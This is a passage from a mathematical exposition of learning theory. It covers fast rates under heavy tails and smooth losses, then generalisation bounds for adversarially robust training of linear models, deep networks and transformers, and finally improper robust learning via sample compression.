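Few people would search the segments between a trained neural network and every other network. The alternative is to use the approximate condition from the previous section, E(h − h*)² ≤ 2e + 4a, where e is the excess risk of h and a = E(h* − f₀)² is the approximation error of the best network h*. The slightly sharper bound (√a + √(a + e))² also holds, with equality in the two-constant example.

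*Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* extends the localised theorem to this case. For bounded data and a network with P parameters, the excess risk is at most

C L²(P ln n + x)/n + 2a,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and the logarithm also involves the weight limits and the size of the inputs. Truncation extends the result to sub-Gaussian data. To generate samples within Wasserstein distance ε of the target, apart from a term of order √a, it takes a number of examples of order 1/ε², where earlier analyses of flow matching needed 1/ε⁴. Those analyses also assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient of the training objective to be large wherever the objective is far from its minimum. The new one does not, but it assumes that training finds the exact empirical minimiser.

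The term 2a does not shrink with n. In the two-constant example it is 0.49, although the excess risk is never more than 0.01. The global bound for a fixed class tends to zero, so the approximate condition helps only while a is small compared with that bound. The conversion to Wasserstein distance also multiplies the error by the exponential of the learned flow's time-averaged Lipschitz constant. An average of 10 would multiply the error by about 22,000.

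In the paper's experiments, four-layer networks learned distributions in 2 to 32 dimensions. For rectified flow, the variant with straight-line paths, the excess error fell roughly as 1/n in every case. These networks used an unbounded activation that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Heavy tails

Talagrand's inequality and the contraction step for squared loss both require bounded quantities. If the noise has heavy tails, the range b − a in the localised theorem is infinite, and in practice a few examples account for most of the training loss.

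Mendelson's small-ball method avoids both tools. Write ξ = y − h*(x) for the noise and g = h − h*. The excess squared loss is

g(x)² − 2ξg(x),

and the empirical minimiser makes its sample average at most zero. The first part can only cause trouble by being too small on the sample, and heavy tails do not make it small. The small-ball condition asks that |g(x)| be at least κ√(E g²) with probability at least ε, for fixed positive κ and ε and every g. About a fraction ε of the sample then has g² ≥ κ²E g², so the sample average of g² is at least about εκ²E g², and outliers can only raise it. For Gaussian g and κ = 1/2, this is 0.15 E g².

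In a convex class E[ξg] ≤ 0, so the minimiser satisfies

εκ² E g² ≤ 2(Ê − E)[ξg], approximately.

The left side grows with the square of the size of g and the right side only in proportion to it, so g must be small. Because the right side is linear in g, bounding it requires no contraction, only some finite moments. The small-ball condition fails for classes that contain indicators of rare events. An indicator that equals 1 with probability 0.001 is zero otherwise, so ε cannot exceed 0.001.

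Heavy tails can still slow down least squares. Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, which they revised in November 2026, bound its squared error when the noise has m > 1 finite moments. For a bounded class with sup-norm entropy of order ε^(−p), p < 2, and no smoothness to exploit, the bound is of order

n^(−2/(2+p)) + n^(−(1−1/m)),

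up to logarithms and approximation error. With finite variance and nothing more, the second term is 1/√n, and the fast rate is lost. At p = 1, three moments restore it. Smoothness also helps. For Lipschitz functions on an interval, finite variance is enough for n^(−0.6), close to the n^(−2/3) for light tails.

The error bound also grows faster as the required confidence rises. When the data are only assumed to have finite variance, the sample mean can be off by t standard errors with probability of order 1/t². Olivier Catoni's robust estimator reduces this probability to order exp(−t²). For a failure probability of one in a million, t is about 1,000 for the sample mean and 4 for Catoni's estimator, up to constants.

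### Robust regression with deep networks

The Huber loss brings this kind of robustness to regression. It is quadratic for errors up to τ and linear beyond, so its slope never exceeds τ. Ding and colleagues analyse ReLU networks of depth D and width W trained with it. They assume that the true function and the clipped network outputs are bounded, that the noise has conditional mean zero and a bounded conditional m-th moment for some m > 1, and that τ exceeds a fixed threshold. The effective sample size is

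ñ = n/((DW)² ln(DW)).

The root mean square distance between the trained network and the true function is then at most, up to constants and logarithms, the sum of an approximation error, a bias of order τ^(−(m−1)) from changing the loss, and a statistical error:

| Noise and threshold | Statistical error |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 2, τ well below ñ^(1/m) | √(τ/ñ) |
| 1 < m < 2, τ well below ñ^(1/m) | τ/√ñ |
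| τ well above ñ^(1/m) | ñ^(−(1−1/m)/2) |

For m = 2, the best τ is of order ñ^(1/3) and gives a squared error of order ñ^(−2/3), apart from approximation error. A very large τ makes the method behave like least squares, with an error of order ñ^(−1/2).

In 2024, Fan and colleagues obtained exponentially small failure probabilities only for τ well below ñ^(1/m), and they assumed finite variance. Ding and colleagues obtain them for every τ above the threshold, even when the noise has infinite variance. They prove a similar result for quantile regression with no moment assumption on y, provided its conditional density is bounded and stays away from zero near the quantile. That statistical error is of order 1/√ñ.

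The main tool combines truncation with chaining. The proof introduces random signs, then cuts off the functions wherever the largest of them exceeds a level M. Chaining with covers on the sample bounds what is left, and the expected size of the part above M bounds the error from the cut. The best M balances the two, so the class needs no uniform bound. The guarantee is numerically weak, since a network of depth 5 and width 50 has ñ of about 3 at a million examples.

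### Smooth losses with no global Lipschitz constant

Squared loss is a problem even without heavy tails, because its slope grows with the error. Bounding the slope through the size of the predictions gives an excess risk of order B²R²/√n for linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ R, however well the best one fits. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010), replace the Lipschitz constant with a bound S on the second derivative of the loss. For a non-negative loss, the excess risk of the empirical minimiser is then of order

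S·Rad² + √(S·R(h*))·Rad,

up to logarithms, where Rad is the largest Rademacher average of H on any sample of size n. The first term alone remains if some hypothesis has zero risk, and for linear predictors it is SB²R²/n. No variance condition is necessary. With B = 10, R = 1, n = 1,000,000 and a best risk of 0.01, the expression is 0.0016 for squared loss, compared with 0.1 from the crude bound, before constants and logarithms.

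An S-smooth non-negative function φ has a small slope wherever its value is small. A step of length |φ′(t)|/S from t against the slope lowers φ by at least φ′(t)²/(2S), and φ cannot go below zero, so |φ′(t)| ≤ √(2Sφ(t)). The loss therefore has a small effective Lipschitz constant at good hypotheses, as *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also explains. Hinge loss lacks this property because it has a corner, and for nonparametric classes its excess risk can be of order 1/√n even when the data are separable.

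The contraction inequality cannot use this flatness directly. A hypothesis with small average loss may still have a large loss, and hence a steep slope, on a few examples, and which examples these are varies from one hypothesis to another. The proof therefore goes back to covers. The inequality for φ′ implies that

(φ(t) − φ(s))² ≤ S(φ(t) + φ(s))(t − s)².

If two hypotheses have empirical risk at most r and their predictions differ by at most ε at every sample point, then the root mean square difference between their losses is at most ε√(2Sr), by averaging over the sample. A cover of H in the largest difference on the sample therefore gives a cover of the localised loss class. Dudley's integral then bounds the localised average by √(Sr)·Rad, up to logarithms, so the critical radius is of order S·Rad². The logarithms come from bounding the covering numbers of H in terms of Rad, as in Foster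 and Rakhlin's inequality for several outputs.

Under stronger assumptions, the rate can be faster than 1/n. *Fast Rates of ERM and Stochastic Approximation* (2018) studies smooth convex losses with d parameters under an error-bound condition, which bounds the distance from a parameter vector to the nearest minimiser in terms of the vector's excess risk. In the most favourable case, the squared distance is at most a constant times the excess risk, and the best risk is no larger than order d(ln n)/n. The excess risk is then of order (d(ln n)/n)² once n is large enough. This proof also uses covering numbers, but applies them to the gradients of the loss.

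## Adversarial risk: bounds for linear models and neural networks

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a predictor fail. Adversarial training, or training on such inputs, makes a network more robust on the training set, but much of the gain can disappear on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified about 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They ask whether Rademacher averages could explain this gap.

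### The adversarial Rademacher average

Let U(x) be the perturbation set of x, for example all inputs within distance ε of x in some norm. The adversarial loss of h on (x, y) is the largest value of ℓ(h(x′), y) over x′ in U(x), and the adversarial risk is its expectation. Write F̃ for the class of adversarial losses. Its Rademacher average is

Rad_S(F̃) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(h(x′), yᵢ) ].

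For a fixed h, the adversarial loss is a function of one example, and it lies in [0,1] if ℓ does. Symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality therefore still apply, and the earlier high-probability bounds hold for adversarial risk if we replace F with F̃ and the empirical risk with the average adversarial loss on the sample.

The sample average of the loss must use the true maximum over U(xᵢ). For neural networks, computing this maximum is NP-hard in general. Practical attacks only give a lower bound on it, so using the loss an attack finds can make the guarantee false.

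Suppose ℓ(h(x), y) = φ(y h(x)), where φ is non-increasing and L-Lipschitz, as for the hinge, logistic and ramp losses. Because φ is non-increasing, the adversarial loss is φ applied to the worst-case margin, the minimum of y h(x′) over x′ in U(x). If F̃ is the class of adversarial losses and H̃ is the class of worst-case margins, contraction removes φ and gives Rad_S(F̃) ≤ L · Rad_S(H̃).

The minimum over x′ remains, and the Rademacher average of H can't control it. Suppose all labels are 1 and every function in H is zero at the sample points. For each subset of the sample, let H contain a function that dips to −1 close to the points in that subset and nowhere else. The Rademacher average of H on the sample is zero. But the worst-case margins are −1 on the chosen subset and 0 on the rest, so they can match any pattern of signs, and their Rademacher average is 1/2. Some classes that are easy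 to learn without attacks therefore have no uniform guarantee under attack.

### The worst-case margin of a linear predictor

For linear predictors we can calculate the minimum. If the attack adds a vector v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, the margin becomes y w·x + y w·v. The second term is at least −ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w, and some v achieves this value. The worst-case margin is therefore

y w·x − ε‖w‖∗.

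In a largest-coordinate attack, which may change every coordinate by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

The penalty ε‖w‖∗ depends on the weights but not on the example. Let s be the average of the random signs, and let D be the largest dual norm of any weight vector in the class. The Rademacher average of the worst-case margins is

E_σ sup over w of [ (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢ w·xᵢ − ε s ‖w‖∗ ].

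The first part contributes at most the clean average, Rad_S(H), since σᵢyᵢ is again a random sign. The second part can be positive only when s is negative, and it is then at most ε|s|D. The mean of |s| is at most 1/√n, and by symmetry half of it comes from negative values. Hence

Rad_S(H̃) ≤ Rad_S(H) + εD/(2√n).

Yin and colleagues proved this for attacks measured by their largest coordinate, without the factor 1/2 in the last term. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh independently found a similar upper bound. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved the version with the factor 1/2, which covers attacks measured in any p-norm, in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020).

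If the weights satisfy the Euclidean bound ‖w‖ ≤ B and the attack is limited in its largest coordinate, then D = B√d, attained by a weight vector with d equal entries. The extra term therefore grows like ε√d. For B = 1, inputs of length 1, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it is at most 5/√n, five times the clean bound of 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the bound on the extra term is 0.05 and the clean bound is 0.01.

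Both papers also prove a lower bound of the same order. Let u = (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ. Reversing every sign leaves the expectation unchanged, and so does replacing w with −w, so Rad_S(H̃) equals each of

E sup [ w·u − εs‖w‖∗ ], E sup [ −w·u + εs‖w‖∗ ] and E sup [ w·u + εs‖w‖∗ ].

The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum. Averaging the outer two expressions cancels the penalty and leaves the clean average. Averaging the last two cancels w·u and leaves εD times the mean positive part of s, which is at least 1/(2√(2n)) by Khintchine's inequality. Therefore

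Rad_S(H̃) ≥ max( Rad_S(H), εD/(2√(2n)) ).

In the example, the average lies between 0.035 and 0.06.

### Matching the weight norm to the attack

If the q-norm of the weights is at most B and the attack is measured in the r-norm, Awasthi and colleagues show that

D = B · max( 1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/q) ).

The extra term does not depend on the dimension exactly when 1/r + 1/q ≥ 1. Euclidean weight limits meet this condition for Euclidean attacks, but an attack limited only in its largest coordinate requires q = 1, which limits the sum of the absolute weights. Yin and colleagues tested this kind of limit, in the form of a penalty, in adversarial training on MNIST. A larger penalty reduced the gap between adversarial error on the training set and on the test set, both for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images and for a four-layer network trained on the whole dataset.

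Changing the norm also changes which classifiers the class contains. A vector with 10,000 equal entries and Euclidean length 1 has absolute weights that sum to 100. If a good classifier needs weights spread this widely, B must rise to 100 under the q = 1 constraint, and the extra term returns to its old value.

Awasthi and colleagues also improved the bound for unperturbed inputs when the weights have bounded q-norm, with 1 < q < 2. The older bound takes the p-norm of each input, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and then the root sum of squares of those norms. The new bound takes the root sum of squares over the examples in each coordinate, and then the p-norm across coordinates, which never gives a larger value. If the sample consists of 10,000 different unit coordinate vectors and p = 4, the new order reduces the bound by a factor of 10, and a better constant reduces it slightly more.

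### How much harder an attack makes linear learning

The example with d = 10,000 involves an extreme attack. Changing 10,000 coordinates by 0.1 each moves an input a Euclidean distance of 10, although the input's length is only 1. The ratio of the extra term to the clean bound is half the ratio of the attack's length, ε√d, to the input's length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a common attack changes each by up to 8/255, which moves the image a distance of at most about 1.7. If the root mean square pixel value is 0.5, the image has length 28, and the extra term is about 3% of the clean bound.

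Yin and colleagues varied this ratio by resizing MNIST images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, then rescaling them to keep each image's Euclidean length the same. At a given ε, each increase in size doubles the maximum Euclidean length of the attack. The adversarial generalisation gap of linear classifiers grew with the number of pixels, which is consistent with the bound.

However, the lower bound on Rad_S(H̃) does not prove that adversarial risk is harder to estimate. For a given w, the penalty ε‖w‖∗ is the same on every example, so it cancels when we subtract the average worst-case margin on the sample from its expectation. The uniform gap is therefore exactly the same for worst-case margins as for clean margins. The Rademacher average rises only because H̃ contains many different constant shifts, and the supremum can select among them according to the average sign s, even though a constant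 has no gap between its sample average and its expectation.

The shift can matter once we apply a nonlinear loss, but for the ramp loss its effect is limited. No clean margin exceeds BR when ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ R. If the penalty is BR or more, every worst-case margin is at most zero and every ramp loss is 1. We can therefore replace any penalty above BR with BR without changing a single loss. The earlier calculation then gives, for ramp losses with parameter γ,

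Rad_S(F̃) ≤ 3BR/(2γ√n),

for every dimension and every ε. In the example this is 0.015/γ, while contraction followed by the bound on H̃ gives 0.06/γ. The weight vector with equal entries, which makes the extra term so large, loses 10 from every margin, while no clean margin exceeds 1. Its adversarial loss is 1 on every training example and every test example, so it has no gap at all. For linear predictors, the main cost of a strong attack is a higher training loss.

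Yin and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under adversarial attack. Chu (2026) remarks in *Concave Certificates* that an attack on a linear model shifts the loss class without making it more complex.

### Why layer peeling breaks for networks

Layer peeling uses the network's linearity in its output weights to remove them first, and it keeps the inputs fixed throughout. Under attack, the worst input depends on all the network's weights, including those just removed. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, w₂ρ(w₁x), where ρ is the ReLU activation, w₁ and x are positive, and the label is 1. The attack reduces x as far as it can if w₂ is positive, and increases x if w₂ is negative. Changing only w₂ can therefore change the hidden unit's input, and the worst-case margin is a minimum of linear functions of w₂ instead of a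 linear function. Xiao and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to a recursion from l − 1 layers to l layers, because the worst inputs for the shorter network are not those for the full one.

The cover that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky built for whole networks has the same problem, because the inputs to each layer now depend on the layers after it.

### Comparing two networks at one input

Covers still work if we compare networks in a different way. Let a and b be the clean losses of two networks as functions of x′, and let x_a and x_b be their maximisers over the same perturbation set. Suppose that a has the larger maximum. Since b(x_b) ≥ b(x_a),

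0 ≤ a(x_a) − b(x_b) ≤ a(x_a) − b(x_a).

The difference between the two adversarial losses is therefore at most the difference between the two clean losses at x_a, or at x_b if b has the larger maximum. Xiao and colleagues call the chosen point an intermediate adversarial example. The proof requires only that this point exists.

The same argument works for minima. For example, on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the minimum of 0.1x′ is 0.05, at x′ = 0.5, and the minimum of −0.1x′ is −0.15, at x′ = 1.5. The minima differ by 0.2, which is less than the difference of 0.3 between the functions at x′ = 1.5.

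So if two hypotheses have losses within ζ of each other everywhere in the perturbation sets, their adversarial losses are within ζ too. A cover of the ordinary losses in the sup norm over all the perturbation sets around the sample is therefore also a cover of the adversarial losses at the same radius. This norm is stricter than the root mean square distance on the sample that Dudley's integral usually needs. The second sample and random signs had removed the need to control losses at points outside the sample, and an attack partly restores it.

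### A bound for deep networks

To cover a network at every possible input, Xiao and colleagues cover its weights. Suppose that layer j has a weight matrix of Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ, the activation is ReLU, and the attack is Euclidean, so that no attacked input is longer than R + ε. Changing the j-th matrix by δⱼ moves the output by at most

(R + ε) δⱼ · (product of the other norm limits),

wherever the attack has moved the input. Changing all the layers one after another adds up these errors. The metric entropy of the adversarial class is therefore at most the sum of the metric entropies of the weight matrices, and the volume argument bounds each of those. If P is the total number of weights and the loss is 1-Lipschitz, Dudley's integral then gives

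Rad_S(F̃) ≤ (24/√n) (R + ε) M₁M₂⋯M_l √( P ln(3l) ).

For width h, this is of order (R + ε) h √(l ln l) M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n. For attacks in a p-norm with p > 2, R is measured in the same norm and the bound has an extra factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is √d when p = ∞. A multiclass version has no separate factor for the number of classes, but this number affects P and the norm of the last layer.

The bound is large because it depends explicitly on the number of weights. A network with 20 layers, width and input dimension 100, one output, and Frobenius norm 1 in every layer has about 190,000 weights. For inputs of length 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 233, compared with 0.063 from layer peeling without an attack. The network's output can never exceed 1.1, and the bound would fall below that trivial limit only with about 450 million examples.

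Xiao and colleagues describe their bound's dependence on depth and width as comparable to that of the spectral bound for clean risk, whose last factor lies between l^(3/2) and l^(3/2)h. This compares their bound with the least favourable case of the spectral bound. Their bound also multiplies Frobenius norms, which are larger than the spectral norms in the spectral bound. This is easy to fix, because the volume argument works in any norm and the weight cover therefore gives the same formula with spectral norms. For the earlier network with 19 orthogonal layers, the change lowers the bound by a factor of 10^19, to about 233.

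Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (R + ε) M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n for a suitable activation and dataset. The upper bound is larger by a factor of about h√(l ln l), so the two results don't settle whether any dependence on width is necessary. The lower bound concerns worst-case margins, and its proof reduces the problem to linear predictors, where the contribution of ε comes from constant shifts. Yin and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound with a term of order ε√(d/n) for networks under ℓ∞ attacks, when only the product of the spectral norms is bounded.

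For one hidden layer with k units, Awasthi and colleagues had already obtained an upper bound of order √(dk), which the newer theorem matches. They also tried to remove the dependence on dimension by counting the patterns of active and inactive hidden units that the attacked examples can produce. Under further assumptions, the number of patterns is at most k raised to a power of order 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 this power is of order 100, so removing the dimension makes the bound much larger unless the attack is strong.

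### Covering the perturbations as well

We can also make the inputs fixed again by replacing each perturbation set with a finite grid. In 2022, Waleed Mustafa, Yunwen Lei and Marius Kloft used this idea to derive bounds for general attacks. If the predictors vary slowly with the input, rounding an attacked input to the nearest grid point changes the loss only slightly. The n examples and their grid points form an expanded sample, and a cover that is accurate at every point in this sample also covers the adversarial losses, up to the rounding error.

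The expanded sample does not depend on the weights, so layer-by-layer covers can be used again. They must be accurate at every point, like the largest-coordinate covers for many classes. For norm-limited predictors, the metric entropy of such a cover grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. A grid with spacing η has about (1 + 2ε/η)^d points per example, whose logarithm is proportional to d. After the square root in Dudley's integral, the bound has an extra factor of about √d, up to logarithms, instead of an explicit dependence on the width. This helps when the network is much wider than the square root of its input dimension.

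### Bounds on surrogate losses

Before bounds existed for the adversarial loss of deep networks, theorists often replaced that loss with a surrogate that contains no maximum over inputs. Yin and colleagues used one for networks with a single hidden layer. Their surrogate reduces the clean margin by a penalty computed by semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices). The penalty covers the worst attack that changes each coordinate by at most ε. It depends on the weights but not on the example, so the analysis can add a term for the shift to a clean bound, as in the linear case. If the absolute weights in the first layer sum to at most b₁, and the row lengths in the second sum to at most b₂, the extra term is 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n), with no explicit factor of the dimension.

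This gives a valid bound on the adversarial risk, because the surrogate is never smaller than the adversarial loss. But it doesn't bound the robust gap, which is the difference between the adversarial risk and the adversarial training loss. Suppose the surrogate training loss is 0.6, the true adversarial training loss is 0.2, and the surrogate's uniform gap is at most 0.05. The adversarial risk is then at most 0.65, which allows a robust gap of 0.45. More data would shrink the 0.05, but not the 0.4 difference between the two training losses. Xiao and colleagues reject surrogates as explanations of the robust gap for this reason. Surrogates have an advantage as certificates, because we can compute the surrogate training loss exactly but usually can't compute the adversarial one.

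Some surrogates use the loss after a particular attack, such as a single step along the gradient. This loss is at most the adversarial loss, so a bound on its expectation does not bound the adversarial risk. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) studies networks whose layers copy the steps of an optimisation algorithm. It also defines its adversarial class using a particular attack instead of a maximum, then applies vector contraction, covers and Dudley's integral. Its guarantee therefore applies to that attack, and a stronger one could cause a larger loss.

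### Weight norms in trained networks

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 image classifiers from the VGG family of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table gives their results for the 19-layer version on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
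| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The gap in the second row is zero because the model failed completely on both sets. Adversarial training more than doubled the gap on clean images, and the gap on attacked images after such training was even larger.

To connect these gaps with the theory, Xiao and colleagues multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms and divided the product by the fifth percentile of the margin over the training set. Adversarially trained networks consistently had larger values. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and the generalisation gap but made training harder, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely. They hypothesise that networks need large weights to fit attacked examples and that these weights cause poor generalisation.

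Weight norms may help explain why adversarial training worsens the gap on clean images, but they can't explain the difference between 26% and 59%, because both figures come from the same trained network. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to the other factors in the adversarial bound. But for pixel values up to 1, an attack of 8/255 raises R + ε by only about 3%. Most of the increase from the clean bound to the adversarial one comes from the width and the logarithm of the depth, which are absent from their lower bound and may be artefacts of the proof. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the norm-based bounds exceed 10^9 for these networks.

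### A transformer that learns from its prompt

He and Xing (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, apply the covering approach to a one-layer transformer. Each prompt has its own linear rule and contains t Gaussian, noise-free examples of it, followed by a query whose label the model must predict. The attack may change all the inputs in a prompt, within a total Euclidean distance of ε, but not the labels.

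The paper's main question is the effect of positional encoding, the trainable vectors that tell a transformer where each item stands in the prompt. The order of the examples is irrelevant here, so positional encoding adds parameters without adding useful information. For n training prompts, P other parameters and inputs of dimension d, the clean bound is of order

√( P ln t / (nt) ) + C √(d/n),

apart from constants that depend on the model. The second term comes from positional encoding, where C is an assumed limit on how much it can change the model's effective linear rule. This term does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. He and Xing report that the difference between their bounds with and without positional encoding grows under attack. In their simulations, models with positional encoding had larger gaps and were more sensitive to attacks, while longer prompts reduced the gap.

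The simulations are better evidence for this than the bounds. A larger upper bound does not show that a model generalises worse, and the adversarial analysis uses a surrogate for the squared loss. The factor 1/√t in the clean bound also has a problem. Its proof assumes that the distance between two parameter settings is at most a constant times the distance between the d-dimensional linear rules they produce. The transformer has many more than d parameters, so any continuous map from a full-dimensional set of parameter settings to d numbers must give some different settings the same rule, which violates the assumption.

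### Adding the growth of the loss

Chu avoids covering the network by separating the adversarial loss into the clean loss and its growth, meaning the largest amount by which the attack can increase it. The Rademacher average of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their averages, so the adversarial average exceeds the clean one by at most the average of the growth functions. That in turn is at most the largest mean growth on the sample. If every loss is Λ-Lipschitz in the input, the added complexity is therefore at most

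εΛ.

For a ReLU network and a 1-Lipschitz loss, Λ is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This bound depends on depth and width only through the product, which can grow exponentially with depth.

The extra term loses the factor 1/√n because the proof bounds each signed growth by its absolute value, and the random signs no longer cancel. For a fixed ε, the term therefore stays the same as n grows. Linear models are an exception. Their worst-case margins fall by the same amount on every example, so the signs cancel and the factor 1/√n returns.

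This can still be worthwhile at realistic sample sizes. In the 20-layer example with norms of 1, εΛ is 0.1. Each example's adversarial loss lies between its clean loss and its clean loss plus 0.1, so the adversarial gap is at most the clean gap plus 0.1. Layer peeling bounds the clean gap by about 0.14 at n = 10,000, so the adversarial gap is at most about 0.24. At the same n, the weight cover gives a bound in the hundreds, and it becomes the tighter of the two only with more than 200 billion examples. Neither method gives a useful bound for the trained VGG networks, because their norm products are enormous.

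The Lipschitz bound can be too pessimistic. Chu's concave certificates replace the straight line Λt with the smallest concave function that lies above the growth of the loss for every attack size t. This helps with layers whose response levels off as the attack grows, such as layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a roughly fixed length and includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. With 100 coordinates and a constant of 0.00001, its Lipschitz constant is about 316, but an attack of length 1 can change its output by at most about 20. The certificate for a whole network combines these functions layer by layer.

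Chu also defines the concave complexity of a class as the largest value of this certificate over its members. For linear predictors it does not increase under attack, because the penalty is constant. It bounds the generalisation gap if t is at least the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, which is the average distance probability mass must move to turn one into the other. In dimension d this distance typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), much more slowly than 1/√n. In an example based on the size of GPT-3, with d = 12,288 and a billion examples, Chu compares a depth-and-width factor of 8.13 from the weight-cover bound with n^(−1/d) = 0.998. Both figures omit the weight norms and other constants. Halving the second figure would take 2^12,288 times as much data, so the concave bound compares well only because the weight-cover bound is also too large to be useful.

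In experiments with convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, Chu found no sharp increase in the adversarial accuracy gap as depth or width grew. The gap was larger with 196 pixels than with 3,136, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Chu used a one-step attack, which may miss the worst inputs, and measured only trained networks, whereas a uniform bound must cover every setting of the weights. The experiments therefore don't settle whether the weight-cover bound's dependence on width is necessary.

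## Perturbations for which no uniform guarantee exists

When an adversary can perturb the inputs, finite VC dimension no longer guarantees uniform convergence of the adversarial loss. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 whose adversarial losses have infinite VC dimension.

### A class of isolated dots

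Three discs lie well apart in the plane. Their centres are inputs labelled +1, and an attack can move each input anywhere in its disc. Each of the eight subsets of the discs has a classifier that predicts −1 at one chosen point in each disc of the subset and +1 everywhere else. No chosen point is a centre, and no two classifiers share one, so each disc contains four chosen points.

This class has VC dimension 1. A classifier can label two points −1 only if both are among its own dots, and then every other classifier labels both +1. Therefore, no pair of points receives all four labellings.

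The eight classifiers produce all eight patterns of adversarial loss on the three centres, because an attack on a centre succeeds exactly when the classifier has a dot in that disc. With m discs and 2^m classifiers, the adversarial losses shatter m points, while the VC dimension of the class is still 1. Montasser and colleagues make the dimension of the losses infinite by combining one such family for every m, on separate discs. Each classifier also predicts −1 at the other families' centres, which makes it useless there.

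Let the data be uniform over m centres, with m much larger than the sample size n. Some classifier has a dot in every disc outside the sample and none in the sampled discs. Its adversarial training loss is 0 and its adversarial risk is at least 1 − n/m, so the largest gap between the two can be close to 1 at any sample size.

Neither Rademacher averages nor covering numbers can give a distribution-free guarantee here, because the gap they would have to bound doesn't shrink. As with the dipping functions in the previous section, the adversarial losses on n distinct centres have a Rademacher average of 1/2, while the classifiers have an average of at most 0.045 on any 10,000 points. Covering the adversarial losses at root mean square radius 1/4 takes more than 2^(0.18n) functions, so their metric entropy at that radius grows in proportion to n.

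### Why every learner inside the class fails

A large uniform gap doesn't rule out learning, since a learner might avoid the bad classifiers. Montasser and colleagues show that no proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of the class, can avoid them here.

The construction uses 3n discs and keeps only the classifiers with dots in exactly n of them. The data are uniform over the centres of 2n discs chosen at random. Some classifier has all its dots in the other n discs, so its adversarial risk is zero. But the learner sees only n examples, which leave at least half of the 2n discs unseen. Any classifier it returns has dots in n discs, and it can only guess which unseen discs are outside the chosen 2n. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average, and for some choice of discs it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

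The combined class contains such a family for every n, so no sample size is large enough for all distributions. Every proper rule fails, including minimising the adversarial training loss, even though this minimisation always reaches a training loss of zero.

The bad distribution changes with n. Given enough data from any one of these distributions, a learner would see every disc and succeed. The classifiers are also artificial, but the perturbation sets can be ordinary balls, even on a line. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any neural architecture of practical interest behaves like this.

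### Learning with a predictor outside the class

One possible remedy is a majority vote. No two classifiers in a family share a dot, so a vote of any three of them predicts +1 throughout that family's discs. The vote has zero adversarial risk, although it is not a member of the class.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper rule, one that may return a predictor outside the class, works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their proof uses sample compression, which selects k training examples and reconstructs from them alone a predictor that is correct on the whole sample. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of axis-aligned rectangles in the plane, where the smallest rectangle around the positive examples depends on at most four of them, one for each side.

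Compression gives a guarantee without uniform convergence over the class. Once we fix which k positions in the sample to keep, the reconstructed predictor doesn't depend on the other n − k examples. If its risk exceeds ε, it is correct on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). There are at most n^k ways to choose the positions, so a union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor with no training errors has risk at most

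(k ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k).

For rectangles at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is 0.004. The argument also holds for adversarial risk, provided the reconstructed predictor is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

To build such a predictor for a class of VC dimension d, Montasser and colleagues minimise the adversarial training loss on small subsets of the sample, each with about d examples. Boosting, which repeatedly reweights the data towards current mistakes, then finds a list of these classifiers in which at least 5/9 are correct at every perturbed training input. A random selection from the list still has a correct majority everywhere if its size is of order d*, the dual VC dimension. (This is the VC dimension after exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers.) The vote therefore depends on about d·d* examples, and if some member of the class has zero adversarial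 risk, the sample size for error ε is of order

d·d*/ε, up to logarithms.

Ordinary learning needs only d/ε examples. For linear classifiers d* is of order d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, and ignoring constants, the compression bound could need about three million examples to guarantee an error of 0.1, compared with 100 for ordinary learning.

### Closing the gap with ordinary learning

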